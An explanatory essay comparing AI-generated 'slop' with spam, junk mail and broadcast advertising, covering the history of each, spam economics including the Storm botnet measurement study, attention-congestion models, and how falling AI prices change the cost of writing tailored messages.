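# AI-generated information pollution compared with spam, junk mail and broadcast advertising

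## What information pollution means, and the earlier cases

Information pollution is content that lowers the value of a channel for its users, by using up their attention or by making good content harder to find or trust. A channel is any means of reaching people with messages, such as the post, the telephone, a television station or a search engine. Advertising circulars in a letterbox and fraudulent offers in an email account are both information pollution. Since 2022 people have made the same complaint about text, pictures and video produced in bulk with generative AI, software that creates such material on request. Each earlier kind of pollution spread after it became cheaper to reach people. Governments and the companies that ran the channels responded, at different times, with charges, rights of refusal, advertising rules, filters and lawsuits.

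Writers use the term "information pollution" in different senses. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen used it in 2003 to complain about excess. He blamed "excessive word count and worthless details" for burying useful information, according to a summary of his column that Navas (2003), in *The more you say, the more people tune out your message*, forwarded to a mailing list. One of his examples, retold in the essay *Information Pollution*, was a sign at John F. Kennedy airport that cycled through four screens of accurate text to tell travellers what "Schedules for all JFK flights" would have told them in one. The United Nations' policy brief *From Principles to Practice* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for an oversupply of misleading or false information. First Draft's *Council of Europe Report*, a 2017 study by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, also ties it to rumour and fabrication.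 Nielsen's broader sense suits the history better, since much junk mail was truthful.

Economists like the pollution metaphor because the time people spend sorting through junk is, like factory smoke, a negative externality, meaning a harm that an activity does to others and that the person doing it does not bear. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), which models markets for creative work, sets the burden on everyone's search at β ln(1 + ηD), where D is the volume of AI content on a platform and β and η are constants that govern how fast the burden grows. The formula depends on volume rather than accuracy, so even accurate, properly licensed content would do harm if there were enough of it. Because the curve is logarithmic, each extra item adds less to the burden than the one before, but the total keeps rising. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025)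 proposes measuring pollution by the share of people's attention that polluted content takes, rather than its share of all items. That seems the better measure for most purposes, because content that nobody sees doesn't waste anyone's time.

### Junk mail, spam and slop

Recipients call unsolicited postal advertising "junk mail", while the trade prefers "direct mail". Spam means unsolicited messages sent in bulk, especially by email. The word comes from a sketch by the British comedy troupe Monty Python, in which a restaurant puts the tinned meat Spam in all its dishes and a table of Vikings sings the name until told to shut up. Templeton's *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse* traces the computing sense to the late 1980s and the players of multi-user dungeons, shared text-based worlds where people chatted and built things. These players used "spam" to mean flooding a conversation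 or a database with material from a program. On 31 March 1993 a faulty program posted 200 messages in a row to a group on Usenet, a large network of discussion boards that predated the web, and people who knew the word from the dungeons called it spam. At that stage the offence was repetition rather than advertising.

The historian Finn Brunton later proposed a far wider definition of spam, which James Grimmelmann quotes in a 2013 review for the law journal Jotwell: "the use of information technology infrastructure to exploit existing aggregations of human attention". His definition would cover most of what people now call slop. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing channels, because bulk email has its own costs and remedies.

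Slop is AI-generated content that someone produces with little care and puts before people who did not ask for it. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) traces the word from "soft mud" in the 1700s to food waste and then rubbish in general. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, found that users of the anonymous forum 4chan applied it from 2010 onward to films and other culture they thought lazily made, and that the label moved to AI images once text-to-image programs came out. The analogy with spam became explicit in May 2024, when Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, took up a remark by a poster called deepfates and added that not all AI output is slop, just as not all promotion is spam. He used the word for output that is mindlessly generated and thrust on someone who did not ask for it. One of his examples was a Microsoft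 travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists.

The dictionaries dropped the part of that test about whether anyone wanted the content. Merriam-Webster defines slop as low-quality digital content, usually made in quantity with AI. Many people apparently do want it. Li and Banks describe one AI-generated saga, about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white one, that had drawn 186.5 million views. Views are weak evidence that people wanted to watch, since automated accounts can inflate the count and a feed can start a video that nobody chose. Even so, after studying 516 Reddit posts and comments, Li and Banks called slop "audience-contested", which is probably right, since some viewers enjoy clips that others consider litter.

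### Unwanted, false, persuasive

Critics of AI output often treat several separate complaints as one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent described the danger as AI flooding the world with "too much, low-quality or fake information" until people cannot agree on what is true. Excess, falsehood and a change in what people believe can each occur without the others.

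Suppose a seed merchant posts a catalogue to a household that never ordered one. The prices are correct and the seeds grow. The household throws the catalogue away unread, losing a few seconds and some space in the bin. The catalogue's only fault is that it is unwanted, so a law against false advertising would not apply to it.

Patent medicines were branded remedies, often with secret ingredients, whose makers promised cures for an implausible range of diseases. In the late nineteenth century, their advertisements filled newspaper columns and free almanacs that readers had not requested. The promises were frequently untrue, but enough people believed them to keep the makers in business. All the complaints about information pollution apply to these advertisements, but the truth-in-labelling laws that eventually followed addressed the false claims without limiting the volume of advertising.

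Other combinations are common. A reader may seek out a false rumour and enjoy it. A reminder from a clinic can be true, welcome and persuasive, and few would object to it. Persuasion is also the complaint that people most readily assume without evidence. Researchers can count the messages that reached people and check how many were wrong, but to find out whether the messages changed anyone's mind, they have to compare people who received them with similar people who did not.

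### Who decides what arrives

In a sender-push channel, such as post, telephone or email, the sender decides what arrives. Anyone who has a person's address or number can send them a message, and the recipient can deal with it only after it arrives, unless someone has already set up a way to block it. In a receiver-pull channel, the user asks for the content. The web began as a receiver-pull channel, because a page stayed on its server until someone typed the address or followed a link. Broadcasting mixes the two, because listeners choose the station and the station inserts the advertisements.

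AI content in social media feeds and search results falls in between. A user opens an app or types a query, which looks like pull, but does not pick the items that appear. The person who uploaded a video cannot choose who sees it either. A ranking system makes the choice, using software that orders items by how likely each user is to respond. Its rules are set by the channel operator, the company or public body that runs the channel. On the large platforms, Li and Banks explain, the software treats a like or a share as a sign of interest and supplies more of the same. Jagjit Chawla, a Facebook vice president, has said that the company handles slop no differently from human work. Users can press a "Not interested" button, but research cited by Li and Banks suggests that it often seems to do little. Some operators also pay for popularity. As of August 2026, TikTok's reward programme for creators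 had a threshold of 100,000 views in the previous 30 days.

Search engines created this middle position long before generative AI. Brunton, in a passage that Jotwell reproduces, described search spam as a two-stage trick: "The robot can be tricked, and the human reached." A right to refuse mail from a named sender helps little against search spam, since the user never dealt with a sender. Unlike a letter carrier, the search engine's operator can push an item so far down the ranking that hardly anyone sees it, without deleting it or telling its maker.

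### The earlier floods in order

- Cheap print, from the 1450s. Movable type cut the cost of each copy, and by the early 1700s poor writers around London's Grub Street were turning out pamphlets, satires and sensational stories for whoever would buy them.
- Mass mailings, from 1835. The American Anti-Slavery Society used steam presses and low newspaper postage to send abolitionist papers to Southerners who had not asked for them, printing and delivery both having become cheaper. From 1917 commercial mailers could also reach rural American homes without knowing the occupants' names, which saved them the cost of compiling lists.
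- Radio and television advertising, from 1922 and 1941. The New York station WEAF sold airtime to a property company, and the watchmaker Bulova later bought the first paid television commercial in the United States. One transmission reached every set in range, so the cost per listener fell.
- Telemarketing, from the 1960s. AT&T's flat-rate long-distance service made distant calls cheap for firms that placed many of them, and automatic diallers and recorded messages later cut the labour in each call.
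- The Usenet advertisement of 12 April 1994. Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two lawyers from Phoenix, hired a programmer whose script posted their offer of help with the US "green card" lottery to several thousand newsgroups. A short program did the work of thousands of separate postings.
- Email spam, from the mid-1990s. Advertisers turned mailing-list software on strangers and harvested addresses from Usenet posts. An extra copy needed neither paper nor postage and cost almost nothing.
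- Web content farms, from the late 2000s. Companies such as Demand Media commissioned articles to attract search traffic and sold advertising beside them, usually paying under $20 apiece, according to an article quoted in ArnoldIT's *Demand Media and the Decline of the Content Farm* (2013). Publishing online was already cheap, and the farms made the writing cheaper.
- Generative AI, from 2022. Text-to-image programs and then ChatGPT made a new picture or a new page of prose available for a small fraction of what a person would charge.

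These dates mark when each practice grew large or notorious, and most of the practices had precursors. Templeton records that in 1978 the computer maker DEC sent an advertisement to every West Coast address on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Templeton also records a religious warning sent to every Usenet group in January 1994, three months before Canter and Siegel's message. The religious warning shows that a message can pollute a channel without deceiving or persuading anybody. Its sender posted a separate copy to each group, so readers saw it again in every group they followed, and in quiet groups it was the only message of the day.

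Earlier offenders mostly apologised or went away when other users scolded them. Canter and Siegel were proud of what they had done, announced a consulting business to do the same for others, and wrote a book on how to make a fortune from it. According to Grimmelmann, Brunton's history says that spam changed from bad manners into a legal and technical problem when such people arrived.

In most of these cases, the saving came from copying or delivery. Somebody still had to write the message, and large numbers of people received much the same one. Email spammers learned to vary their wording automatically to get past filters, but they had nothing new to tell each reader. Content farms were the first to reduce the cost of writing itself, by paying writers badly. Shaver (2010), in *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms*, wrote that they shared the belief that online content pays only at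 truly massive scale. Generative AI lets a publisher produce content at that scale without hiring people to write it.

### One more wave, or something new

People disagree mainly about whether that last change matters. On one view, every new medium brings a wave of junk, and institutions and audiences absorb it. The journalist Deni Ellis Béchard takes this view in Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, as does the writer Alex Wright in *AI Slop Is Older Than You Think*, which covers newspapers more fully. Béchard points out that Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 made "grubstreet" a byword for shoddy work, although Johnson had earned his early living there and Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift wrote for the same market. The roughly 8,000 five-cent cinemas open in the United States by 1908 showed a lot of rubbish but also built the film industry. Wright's main example is the penny press. In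 1835 the New York *Sun* ran a made-up six-part story about bat-winged people on the moon, other papers reprinted it as their own, and for decades editors filled columns with recycled scraps. Wright argues that cheap imitation eventually destroyed its own profits and that better newspapers followed.

Ballads, penny papers and cinema are real precedents, but their audiences paid for them, so a seller whose product disgusted people lost money. Recipients of spam email cannot punish the sender this way because they never paid for it. Wright leaves the press's reinvention for a later essay, although that part of the story would show how absorption happens. Béchard concedes that AI raises the stakes, because slop now costs almost nothing to make while its audience bears the burden of doubting what it sees.

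The opposing view is that AI differs in kind, because it removes the cost of writing and can hold a conversation. In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Fard (2025) argue that AI-generated political propaganda is "qualitatively different" from its predecessors. They point out that a newspaper or broadcast is the same for everyone, whereas a language model can fit a message to one person's location, habits and personality. They add that it works at a scale and speed no content farm could match, and that repetition alone tends to make a claim feel truer, though they say this effect needs more research for AI content.

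Their contrast with newspapers and radio leaves out direct mail. Mailers had sorted recipients by age, sex and past purchases since computers became affordable, but they chose among a few prepared letters and could not afford to write a new one for each household. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also made the argument from conversation in *The Economist* in April 2023, warning that AI could form something like intimate relationships with people and use those relationships to change their opinions. A telephone salesman can answer objections, which a leaflet cannot, but a firm has to pay him for every hour he talks, and this limited how many people he could try to persuade.

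Both camps accept that producing content has become far cheaper, but they disagree about what limited earlier kinds of information pollution. The limit is disappearing if it was the expense of paying writers and callers, but much of it may survive if it came from audiences' choices and channel operators' rules.

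## Why cheap sending fills a channel with unwanted messages

A firm that mails, phones or emails strangers has to decide how many of them to contact. The decision depends on the response rate, the share of messages that lead to a sale or whatever else the sender wants. Multiplying the response rate by the profit on a sale gives the average earnings of one message, and sending another message pays as long as those earnings exceed its cost:

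response rate × profit per sale > cost per message

A mailing breaks even when its response rate equals the cost per message divided by the profit per sale. If a letter costs 50 cents and each sale brings a profit of $50, one recipient in a hundred has to buy. The ninety-nine who throw the letter away matter to the firm only because it paid 50 cents to reach each of them.

### Break-even rates from the letterbox to the botnet

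Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) estimate in *Spamalytics* that addressing, producing and delivering a thousand pieces of direct mail costs roughly $250 to $1,000. At $50 profit per sale, the sender breaks even at a response rate of 0.5 to 2 percent. The average campaign got 2.15 percent, according to a trade figure they quote.

In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) compared direct mail, online advertising and email, assuming a $50 profit per sale for each. A reader copied their results into a 2013 discussion on the forum MetaFilter, also titled *The Economics of Spam*. They put the break-even rate for direct mail at "at least 2 percent", which is right only if a letter costs a dollar or more. The cheapest mailings break even at 0.5 percent.

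The rates in the table are new calculations. The costs for display advertising and spam are implied by Rao and Reiley's break-even rates. The telephone row is an illustration that assumes a caller costs the firm $15 an hour and dials 20 numbers in that time. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software and control remotely.

| Channel | Cost per thousand messages | Break-even response rate at $50 profit | Messages per sale at break-even |
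|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mail | $250 to $1,000 | 0.5% to 2% | 200 to 50 |
| Telemarketing (illustration) | $750 | 1.5% | 67 |
| Online display, premium | $5 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| Online display, standard | $1 | 0.002% | 50,000 |
| Spam at retail prices | $0.10 | 0.0002% | 500,000 |
| Spam through wholesale botnet rental | $0.03 | 0.00006% | about 1.7 million |

High costs make senders selective. Suppose a garden supplier has a list of a million addresses. A quarter belong to gardeners, of whom 3 percent would buy, compared with only 0.3 percent of the rest. At 50 cents a letter, the supplier needs 1 percent of recipients to buy to break even, so it writes only to the gardeners. Emailing the whole list costs $100 at the retail price of spam. That is probably less than the supplier would pay to find out which addresses belong to gardeners, so it emails everyone. Kanich and colleagues say a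 perverse result of cheap email is that sending as much as possible is likely to bring the most profit.

Mailings with a low response rate can also be profitable if each sale is worth a lot. *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2003, revised 2008) reports that American households received just over 6 billion credit card offers in 2005 and that 0.3 percent of them drew a response. At 25 cents to a dollar a letter, each response would have cost the card companies between $83 and $333. A bank that expects to earn more than that from a new cardholder will keep mailing.

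The cost in the formula is the cost of one more message. Writing is a separate expense, which the sender pays once and spreads over all the copies. A copywriter's fee of $1,000 adds a tenth of a cent to each of a million letters, and far less to each of several hundred million emails, so the cost of writing did little to limit the volume of identical messages. But telephone sellers and content farms had to pay for each call or article.

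### What one spam campaign earned

Until 2008, most claims about the response rate of spam were anecdotal. An IBM researcher had claimed that spam from a single botnet, Storm, was bringing in "millions and millions of dollars every day", but Kanich and colleagues knew of no public data that could confirm or refute this. They reasoned that the best way to measure spam was to be a spammer, and found a way to do it without adding to the spam in circulation.

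The Storm botnet had three layers. The top layer was a few master servers, which the owners probably managed themselves. The bottom layer was infected "worker" machines, which fetched a message template, a list of addresses and sets of words to vary each message slightly. Proxy machines in the middle passed instructions down and delivery reports back up. Storm automatically made an infected machine a proxy if outside computers could reach it.

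The researchers therefore infected eight reachable machines of their own in a controlled setting, and 75,869 workers connected to them during the study. When instructions passed through these machines, the researchers' software replaced the web addresses in the spam with those of sites they had built. One was a near-exact copy of the online pharmacy Storm was advertising. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error page, and the researchers counted that click as a purchase. A unique code in each link helped them discard visits by the automated programs that security firms use to inspect suspicious sites. They argued that the method could only reduce harm, since Storm would have sent the same messages through other proxies and their pharmacy took no card details.

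The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008, with these results:

| Stage | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the workers' lists | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Messages that reached an inbox | unknown | unknown |
| Visits to the copied pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

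That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million addresses. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) repeats a rate of "about 1 in 3,000,000" from Rao and Reiley, but that rate counts only the messages that mail servers accepted. One in 376 visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy. Nearly all the failures came earlier, when servers refused the message, a filter caught it or the recipient ignored it.

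The 28 orders totaled $2,731.88, much less than it would have cost to hire someone to send the campaign. Kanich and colleagues had seen reports that spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million messages, which would have put the cost above $25,000. *The economics of spam*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a lower retail price of $60 per million, or about $20,900 for the campaign. At the wholesale price of $30 per million in Rao and Reiley's comparison, it would have cost about $10,400.

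Spammers usually worked on commission for online shops, and Kanich and colleagues assumed that the shop kept half the money. A million messages brought in $7.86 in orders, so the sender would have earned less than $4. The retail price of sending spam would have had to be about twenty times lower for the sender to make a profit.

Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, so presumably somebody was making money. Kanich and colleagues suggest that Storm's owners were running the campaign for themselves. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly good. Storm also sent spam that tricked people into installing its software, which only the owners had reason to do, and the address lists for that spam had almost the same mix of email providers as the pharmacy lists. Addresses that Storm collected from infected computers also appeared in both campaigns, but in none of the smaller ones. The owners' main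 expense would have been the labour of building and maintaining the botnet, which Kanich and colleagues guess cost about as much as two or three good programmers.

The botnet could also replace its own machines. Two campaigns spread Storm's software by disguising it as a program for viewing electronic postcards. The researchers substituted a harmless program, and 541 people ran it after messages were sent to about 124 million addresses. That is one in 229,000, more than fifty times the rate at which people tried to buy pills. Kanich and colleagues estimate that such campaigns could have added 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day across the whole of Storm. Sending was cheap partly because the victims paid for the electricity and network connections.

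The eight proxies handled roughly 1.5 percent of Storm's workers. Scaled up to all of them, the pharmacy campaign would have taken in about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it had run continuously. That is good business for a small team, but far less than millions a day. The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only 28 events, and chance could plausibly have made the count 19 or 40. Some buyers might have changed their minds or used cards that failed, while others might have bought again. Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. Their finding that the margin was thin is more reliable. If renting the capacity would have lost money, a defence that raised spammers' costs or blocked somewhat more of their messages could have put some of them out of business, even if it didn't stop every message.

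### What recipients lose

At $25 an hour, the five seconds a person spends recognising and deleting a spam message are worth about 3.5 cents. That is more than a thousand times what the message costs to send through wholesale botnet rental, and about 350 times the retail price, so the recipient bears nearly all of the total cost. A junk letter that takes as long to recognise and throw away also costs the recipient about 3.5 cents, but its sender has paid 25 cents or more and so bears most of the total.

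The difference matters because a sender who ignores the recipient's time will send messages that do more harm than good. For a letter that costs 25 cents to send, counting 3.5 cents for the recipient's time raises the break-even response rate only from 0.5 to 0.57 percent, so a mailer who ignores that time sends slightly too many letters. For spam that somebody reads, the sender breaks even with one sale per 500,000 messages, but the profit from sales covers the readers' time only if about one in 1,400 buys. Spam with a response rate between those two is profitable to send but wasteful overall, unless the buyers themselves gain a great deal.

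Filters lower the cost to recipients, because a message that no one sees takes up no one's time. Rao and Reiley guessed that 1.2 percent of spam reached inboxes. At that rate, the average spam message sent, including blocked ones, still cost recipients about 0.04 cents, roughly four times the retail price of sending it.

Rao and Reiley put the total cost of spam to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion a year. The campaign group Stop Junk Mail (2012) reconstructed the part of this that comes from lost time:

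- Spammers sent about 90 billion messages a day, and 1.2 percent of them, or 1.08 billion, reached an inbox.
- Over a year that makes 394 billion messages. At five seconds each, people spent 547.5 million hours dealing with them.
- At $25 an hour, those hours were worth $13.7 billion.

Spending on servers and anti-spam technology added another $6.5 billion, a figure Rao and Reiley took from earlier work by Ferris Research. They estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. The ratio of spam's total cost to this revenue, which they call the externality ratio, was around 100 to 1, so spam cost other people about $100 for each dollar it earned.

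The five-second estimate may be too long. The economist Joshua Gans asked around and concluded in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) that one second was more accurate. That cuts the time cost to about $2.8 billion and the ratio to under 50. But in an older Pew Research Center survey, 15 percent of email users said they spent half an hour or more a day on spam. People are poor judges of how they spend their time, though, and filters have improved since the survey.

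The share of spam that reaches inboxes matters just as much, and the evidence suggests it is not high. In the Storm study, Kanich and colleagues set up test accounts at several providers. Gmail let about 7 in 100,000 pharmacy messages into the inbox, Yahoo about 2 and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through about 130 in 100,000. If every provider had done as well as that university, the time cost in Rao and Reiley's estimate would fall from $13.7 billion to about $1.5 billion. But many small mail systems had no effective filtering, so the true average share was probably higher.

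The article is also unclear about whose costs these are. Its abstract assigns the $20 billion to Americans, but Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, quotes a sentence from its text that refers to "the total costs of spam worldwide". Stop Junk Mail points out that the calculation counts all the world's spam as a US cost. The time cost is too high either way, because a total for Americans only would include far too many messages, and a worldwide total would value everyone's time at an American wage.

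Stop Junk Mail also objects that the loss is imaginary. It divides the daily total among America's 243.5 million internet users and gets 4.4 messages each, or 22 seconds and 15 cents a day. It argues that nobody would have earned 15 cents in those 22 seconds. That is true, but the loss is still real because people value their time even when they aren't being paid for it. The objection is a reason to value that time at less than the full wage.

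Gans also objects to counting the technology spending as a cost, because the money went to security firms that gained from it. But only the firms' profits are a transfer, because the engineers and servers could have been used for something else.

Rao and Reiley's ratio of 100 therefore deserves little confidence. Their broader claim, that spam costs others much more than it earns, is better supported. Recipients would lose about nine times what spammers earn even if each message took only one second to deal with, spending on anti-spam technology were left out, and spam revenue were $300 million, the higher figure that both Hern and Gans took from the article. Only a much lower inbox rate or a much lower value of time would close the gap, and the technology spending would then have to be counted, because it keeps the inbox rate low.

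Hern reports from the article that car theft costs society about $10 billion and brings thieves about $1 billion in revenue, while driving causes about five cents of harm per mile for about 60 cents of benefit. A working-paper version, Reiley and Rao's *The Economics of Spam*, put spam's ratio of social cost to revenue at only three times that of car theft, whereas these figures would make it ten times.

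In a passage that Gans quotes, Rao and Reiley also calculate that if nobody had spent money on filters, people would have received 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion. They add that the number can't be taken literally, because people would have stopped using email first. Gans concludes that $8 billion to $20 billion a year is the price of a system in which strangers can write to anyone, and he wonders whether it is worth paying.

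Most advertising takes up people's time, as Gans says. Stop Junk Mail argues that spam and junk mail are different because they give recipients nothing in return, whereas television commercials and newspaper advertisements pay for something the audience wants. That is mostly right, although a few recipients do want the goods. Because of this demand, *Using uncensored communication channels to divert spam traffic* (Chiao and MacKie-Mason, 2012) proposes a separate, unfiltered channel where willing buyers and spammers could find each other. The 28 attempted purchases suggest that the demand is real, but tiny compared with the number of people who have to delete the message.

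Filters also made spam more expensive for the sender. If 1.2 percent of messages reached an inbox, a thousand messages that somebody might see cost $2.50 wholesale and more than $8 retail, while standard online display advertising cost about $1 per thousand. This fits *Why email spam is on the decline* (Mitchell, 2013), which linked the dubious little advertisements at the side of Facebook pages to the changing economics of spam and online advertising. Some of the advertisers who once relied on spam had probably found a cheaper way to reach people.

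### Attention as a shared resource

Senders also harm one another. Anderson and de Palma treat a household's attention as common property, like a fishing ground open to anyone. Each message takes attention that other senders' messages would have received, and because its sender doesn't bear that loss, too many messages are sent.

In their model, a household receives n messages and examines φ of them, picking at random because it cannot tell in advance which are worthwhile. Each message then has a φ/n chance of being read. Senders differ in how much they expect to earn from a message if the recipient reads it, and the ones who expect most join first. More keep joining until the last of them only just covers the cost of sending, γ:

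(φ/n) × π(n) = γ

Here π(n) is what the last sender expects to earn from a message that gets read. This is the same break-even rule as before, except that the chance that a message gets read now depends on how many other people are sending.

Suppose a household opens ten advertising letters a week, chosen at random from those it receives, and a hundred firms would like to write to it. The best-placed firm expects to earn 99 cents if its letter is opened, the next 98 cents, and so on down. When a letter costs 40 cents to send, twenty firms write and the household opens half the letters. The twentieth firm just breaks even, because its letter has a one-in-two chance of earning 80 cents. If the cost falls to 10 cents, fifty firms write and the household opens one letter in five. It still opens ten letters, but more of them come from firms that expect to earn less, so the firms' combined expected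 earnings from opened letters, before the cost of sending, drop from $8.95 to $7.45.

The fiftieth firm expects to earn 10 cents from its letter, which covers its costs, so it has no reason to care that joining reduces the other firms' earnings. Its letter lowers every other letter's chance of being opened from 20.4 to 20 percent, which costs the other 49 firms about 15 cents in total. The firm therefore takes more from its rivals than it earns, even without counting the household's trouble.

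In the full model, a household chooses how many letters to open. It keeps opening them until the effort of one more outweighs the average gain from reading one. When cheaper sending brings in senders with less to offer, that average usually falls, and the household opens fewer letters. Good offers are then less likely to be read, both because more letters compete with them and because the household is less willing to look. Making sending more expensive can therefore lead people to read more messages, an argument that supporters of email postage rely on.

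Anderson and de Palma count four kinds of waste in a congested channel:

- Senders pay for messages that no one examines.
- Recipients spend effort on messages about things they don't want.
- Recipients miss offers they would have liked.
- The firms behind those missed offers lose the sales.

Their evidence suggests that the first kind is large. In the United States, 46 percent of some 4 million tons of bulk mail went to landfill or recycling unopened. They also expect congestion to be worst for the recipients advertisers value most, such as households in rich postcodes.

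A crowded channel can fill up with the wrong messages as well as too many of them. Anderson and de Palma call this a Gresham's law of junk mail, after the principle that bad money drives out good. Suppose one type of letter, when opened, earns its sender 90 cents and is worth 10 cents to the reader, while a second type earns its sender 50 cents and is worth 80 cents to the reader. The second type creates more total value, $1.30 against $1.00. But if sending a letter costs 10 cents and there are plenty of firms of the first type, they will keep mailing until only one letter in nine is opened, the point at which they break even. At that rate, a letter of the second type would earn less than 6 cents on average, so its sender stays out. If reading a letter of the first type is more trouble than the 10 cents it is worth, the household stops opening letters, and the channel becomes useless to everybody.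 Anderson and de Palma see something like this in email, and cite a figure that 16 percent of email address changes were due to spam.

The model is theoretical and simplified. It treats the products on offer as unrelated, so firms compete only for attention. When many firms sell the same thing, as with credit cards and Viagra, the overcrowding should be worse because they also compete for the same sale. The model also has recipients pick messages at random, although an envelope or subject line usually hints at what is inside. Anderson and de Palma find that the main results hold when recipients can use these hints, but the congestion shifts to messages that look as if they might be worth reading. They assume that the outside of a message accurately indicates its contents. Spammers have a strong incentive to write misleading subject lines, which would make the sorting less effective and push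 recipients back towards picking at random.

Congestion also depends on who controls access. A television company that runs too many commercials loses viewers and so has a smaller audience to sell to advertisers, which gives it a reason to limit commercials even if it doesn't care about annoying viewers. Anderson and de Palma show that a single profit-seeking owner of a message channel would charge enough to eliminate congestion, because advertisers will pay more for a message that is sure to be read. An ordinary letterbox or open email address has no owner who sells the recipient's attention, so no one loses money when it becomes too crowded to be worth checking.

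## What generative AI makes cheaper, and what has been measured

A mass message costs its sender something to write and something to deliver. If W is the cost of writing a text, D the cost of delivering one copy and n the number of people who receive that same text, then

cost per message = W/n + D

Post, broadcasting and email all lowered the cost of delivering a message (D), while generative AI lowers the cost of writing one (W). For a text sent to a million people, the writing cost per recipient (W/n) was already tiny, so AI saves the sender very little. It saves the most when every recipient gets a different text (n = 1).

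### The price of a page

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. A slide deck by the investment firm BOND gives a rule of thumb from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that 100 tokens make about 75 words, so a 500-word page takes about 670 tokens. OpenAI charges $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its GPT-6 models, or about 0.03 cents a page. GPT-6.2 Astra, a far more capable model, costs $40 per million according to the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), or about 2.7 cents a page. These prices exclude charges for the user's instructions and for any reasoning the model does before it answers. Counting output charges alone, a content farm that once paid a freelancer $20 for an article could get about 60,000 pages from Luna for that amount.

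On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its previous Luna model by roughly 80 percent, to $1.20 per million output tokens, three weeks after launching it, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). On 22 September it released the current model at less than half that price, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). The price of generating a page with OpenAI's cheapest line of models therefore fell from about 0.4 cents to 0.03 cents in under three months.

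Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games over time. That price fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In the most striking case, the price of scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, between five- and tenfold a year, and finds that running the newest models has become more expensive.

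The 13-fold figure is probably too high for junk content, because models could write a passable product description or a dull blog post years ago. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest when a level of ability is new, and that two years later the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year. They also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

### When every copy can be different

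Writing a thousand 100-word messages costs $1,250 if a person paid $15 an hour spends five minutes on each. Generating them with Luna costs about 7 cents. The table adds each of these writing costs to the price of the cheapest direct mail and to the retail price of spam.

| Channel | Same text for everyone | A person writes each one | GPT-6 Luna writes each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mail | $250 | $1,500 | $250.07 |
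| Email spam | $0.10 | $1,250.10 | $0.17 |

A direct mailer can now send every household an individually written letter for almost the same price as a form letter. The benefit is less clear for a spammer, because writing a separate text for each message raises the total cost by two-thirds. At a profit of $50 per sale, the spammer then needs one sale per 300,000 messages to break even, instead of one per 500,000. Varying the text may still be profitable if it gets more messages past spam filters.

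Tailoring a message also requires knowing something about the recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested tailored phishing emails, which try to trick recipients into giving away passwords or money, on 7,700 people. The software searched the web for each person's address and wrote an email based on what it found. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing. The study calls the cost of this minimal, but that depends on what the sender is selling. OpenAI charges one cent for a web search, which is 150 times what Luna charges to write the message. One search per recipient brings the price of a thousand emails to just over $10, about a hundred times that of plain spam, and tripling the response would not come close to covering that on a $50 sale. A fraudster who takes $5,000 from each victim would break even with about one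 victim per 490,000 emails, nearly the same rate as an ordinary spammer needs when selling pills. Cheap tailoring therefore helps fraud much more than it helps ordinary advertising, at least until senders find a cheaper way to look people up.

Spoken conversation has become cheaper too, though by less. OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute for GPT-Live 1, a model that speaks with people, and bills some extras separately. The base rate comes to $3 an hour, compared with the $15 assumed earlier for a human caller. A firm still pays for every minute of talk, so telephone selling has not become nearly free the way email did.

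### Effort as a sign of seriousness

People who judge many submissions have long treated the work behind each one as a clue to the sender's commitment. An editor could assume that someone who had written a whole manuscript cared about it, and a politician's staff could take a personal letter more seriously than a printed postcard. In a 1973 paper on how job applicants prove their ability, the economist Michael Spence explained that a signal is informative only if it takes too much effort or money for people who lack the quality it stands for.

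Suppose a letter to a planning office takes half an hour to write. A resident whose house stands beside a proposed road would be willing to spend two hours on it, and a man with a passing opinion would spend only a minute. Only the resident writes, so the office learns from her letter that she cares. If a letter takes thirty seconds, both of them write, and the office cannot tell from the letters which of them cares more.

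Judging letters by the effort behind them was unfair to people who cared but had little time or wrote poor English, and AI makes it easier for them to be heard. An official may well prefer a clear letter written with AI to a muddled one that took all night. But the official then has to judge each letter by its argument, which takes longer than judging it by effort.

Public comments show what happens when the signal fails. A US federal agency must usually publish a draft of a new rule and invite comments from anyone, which it collects in a file called a docket. Agencies are supposed to weigh the arguments rather than count the comments on each side, but a lopsided count can still influence a decision or its press coverage.

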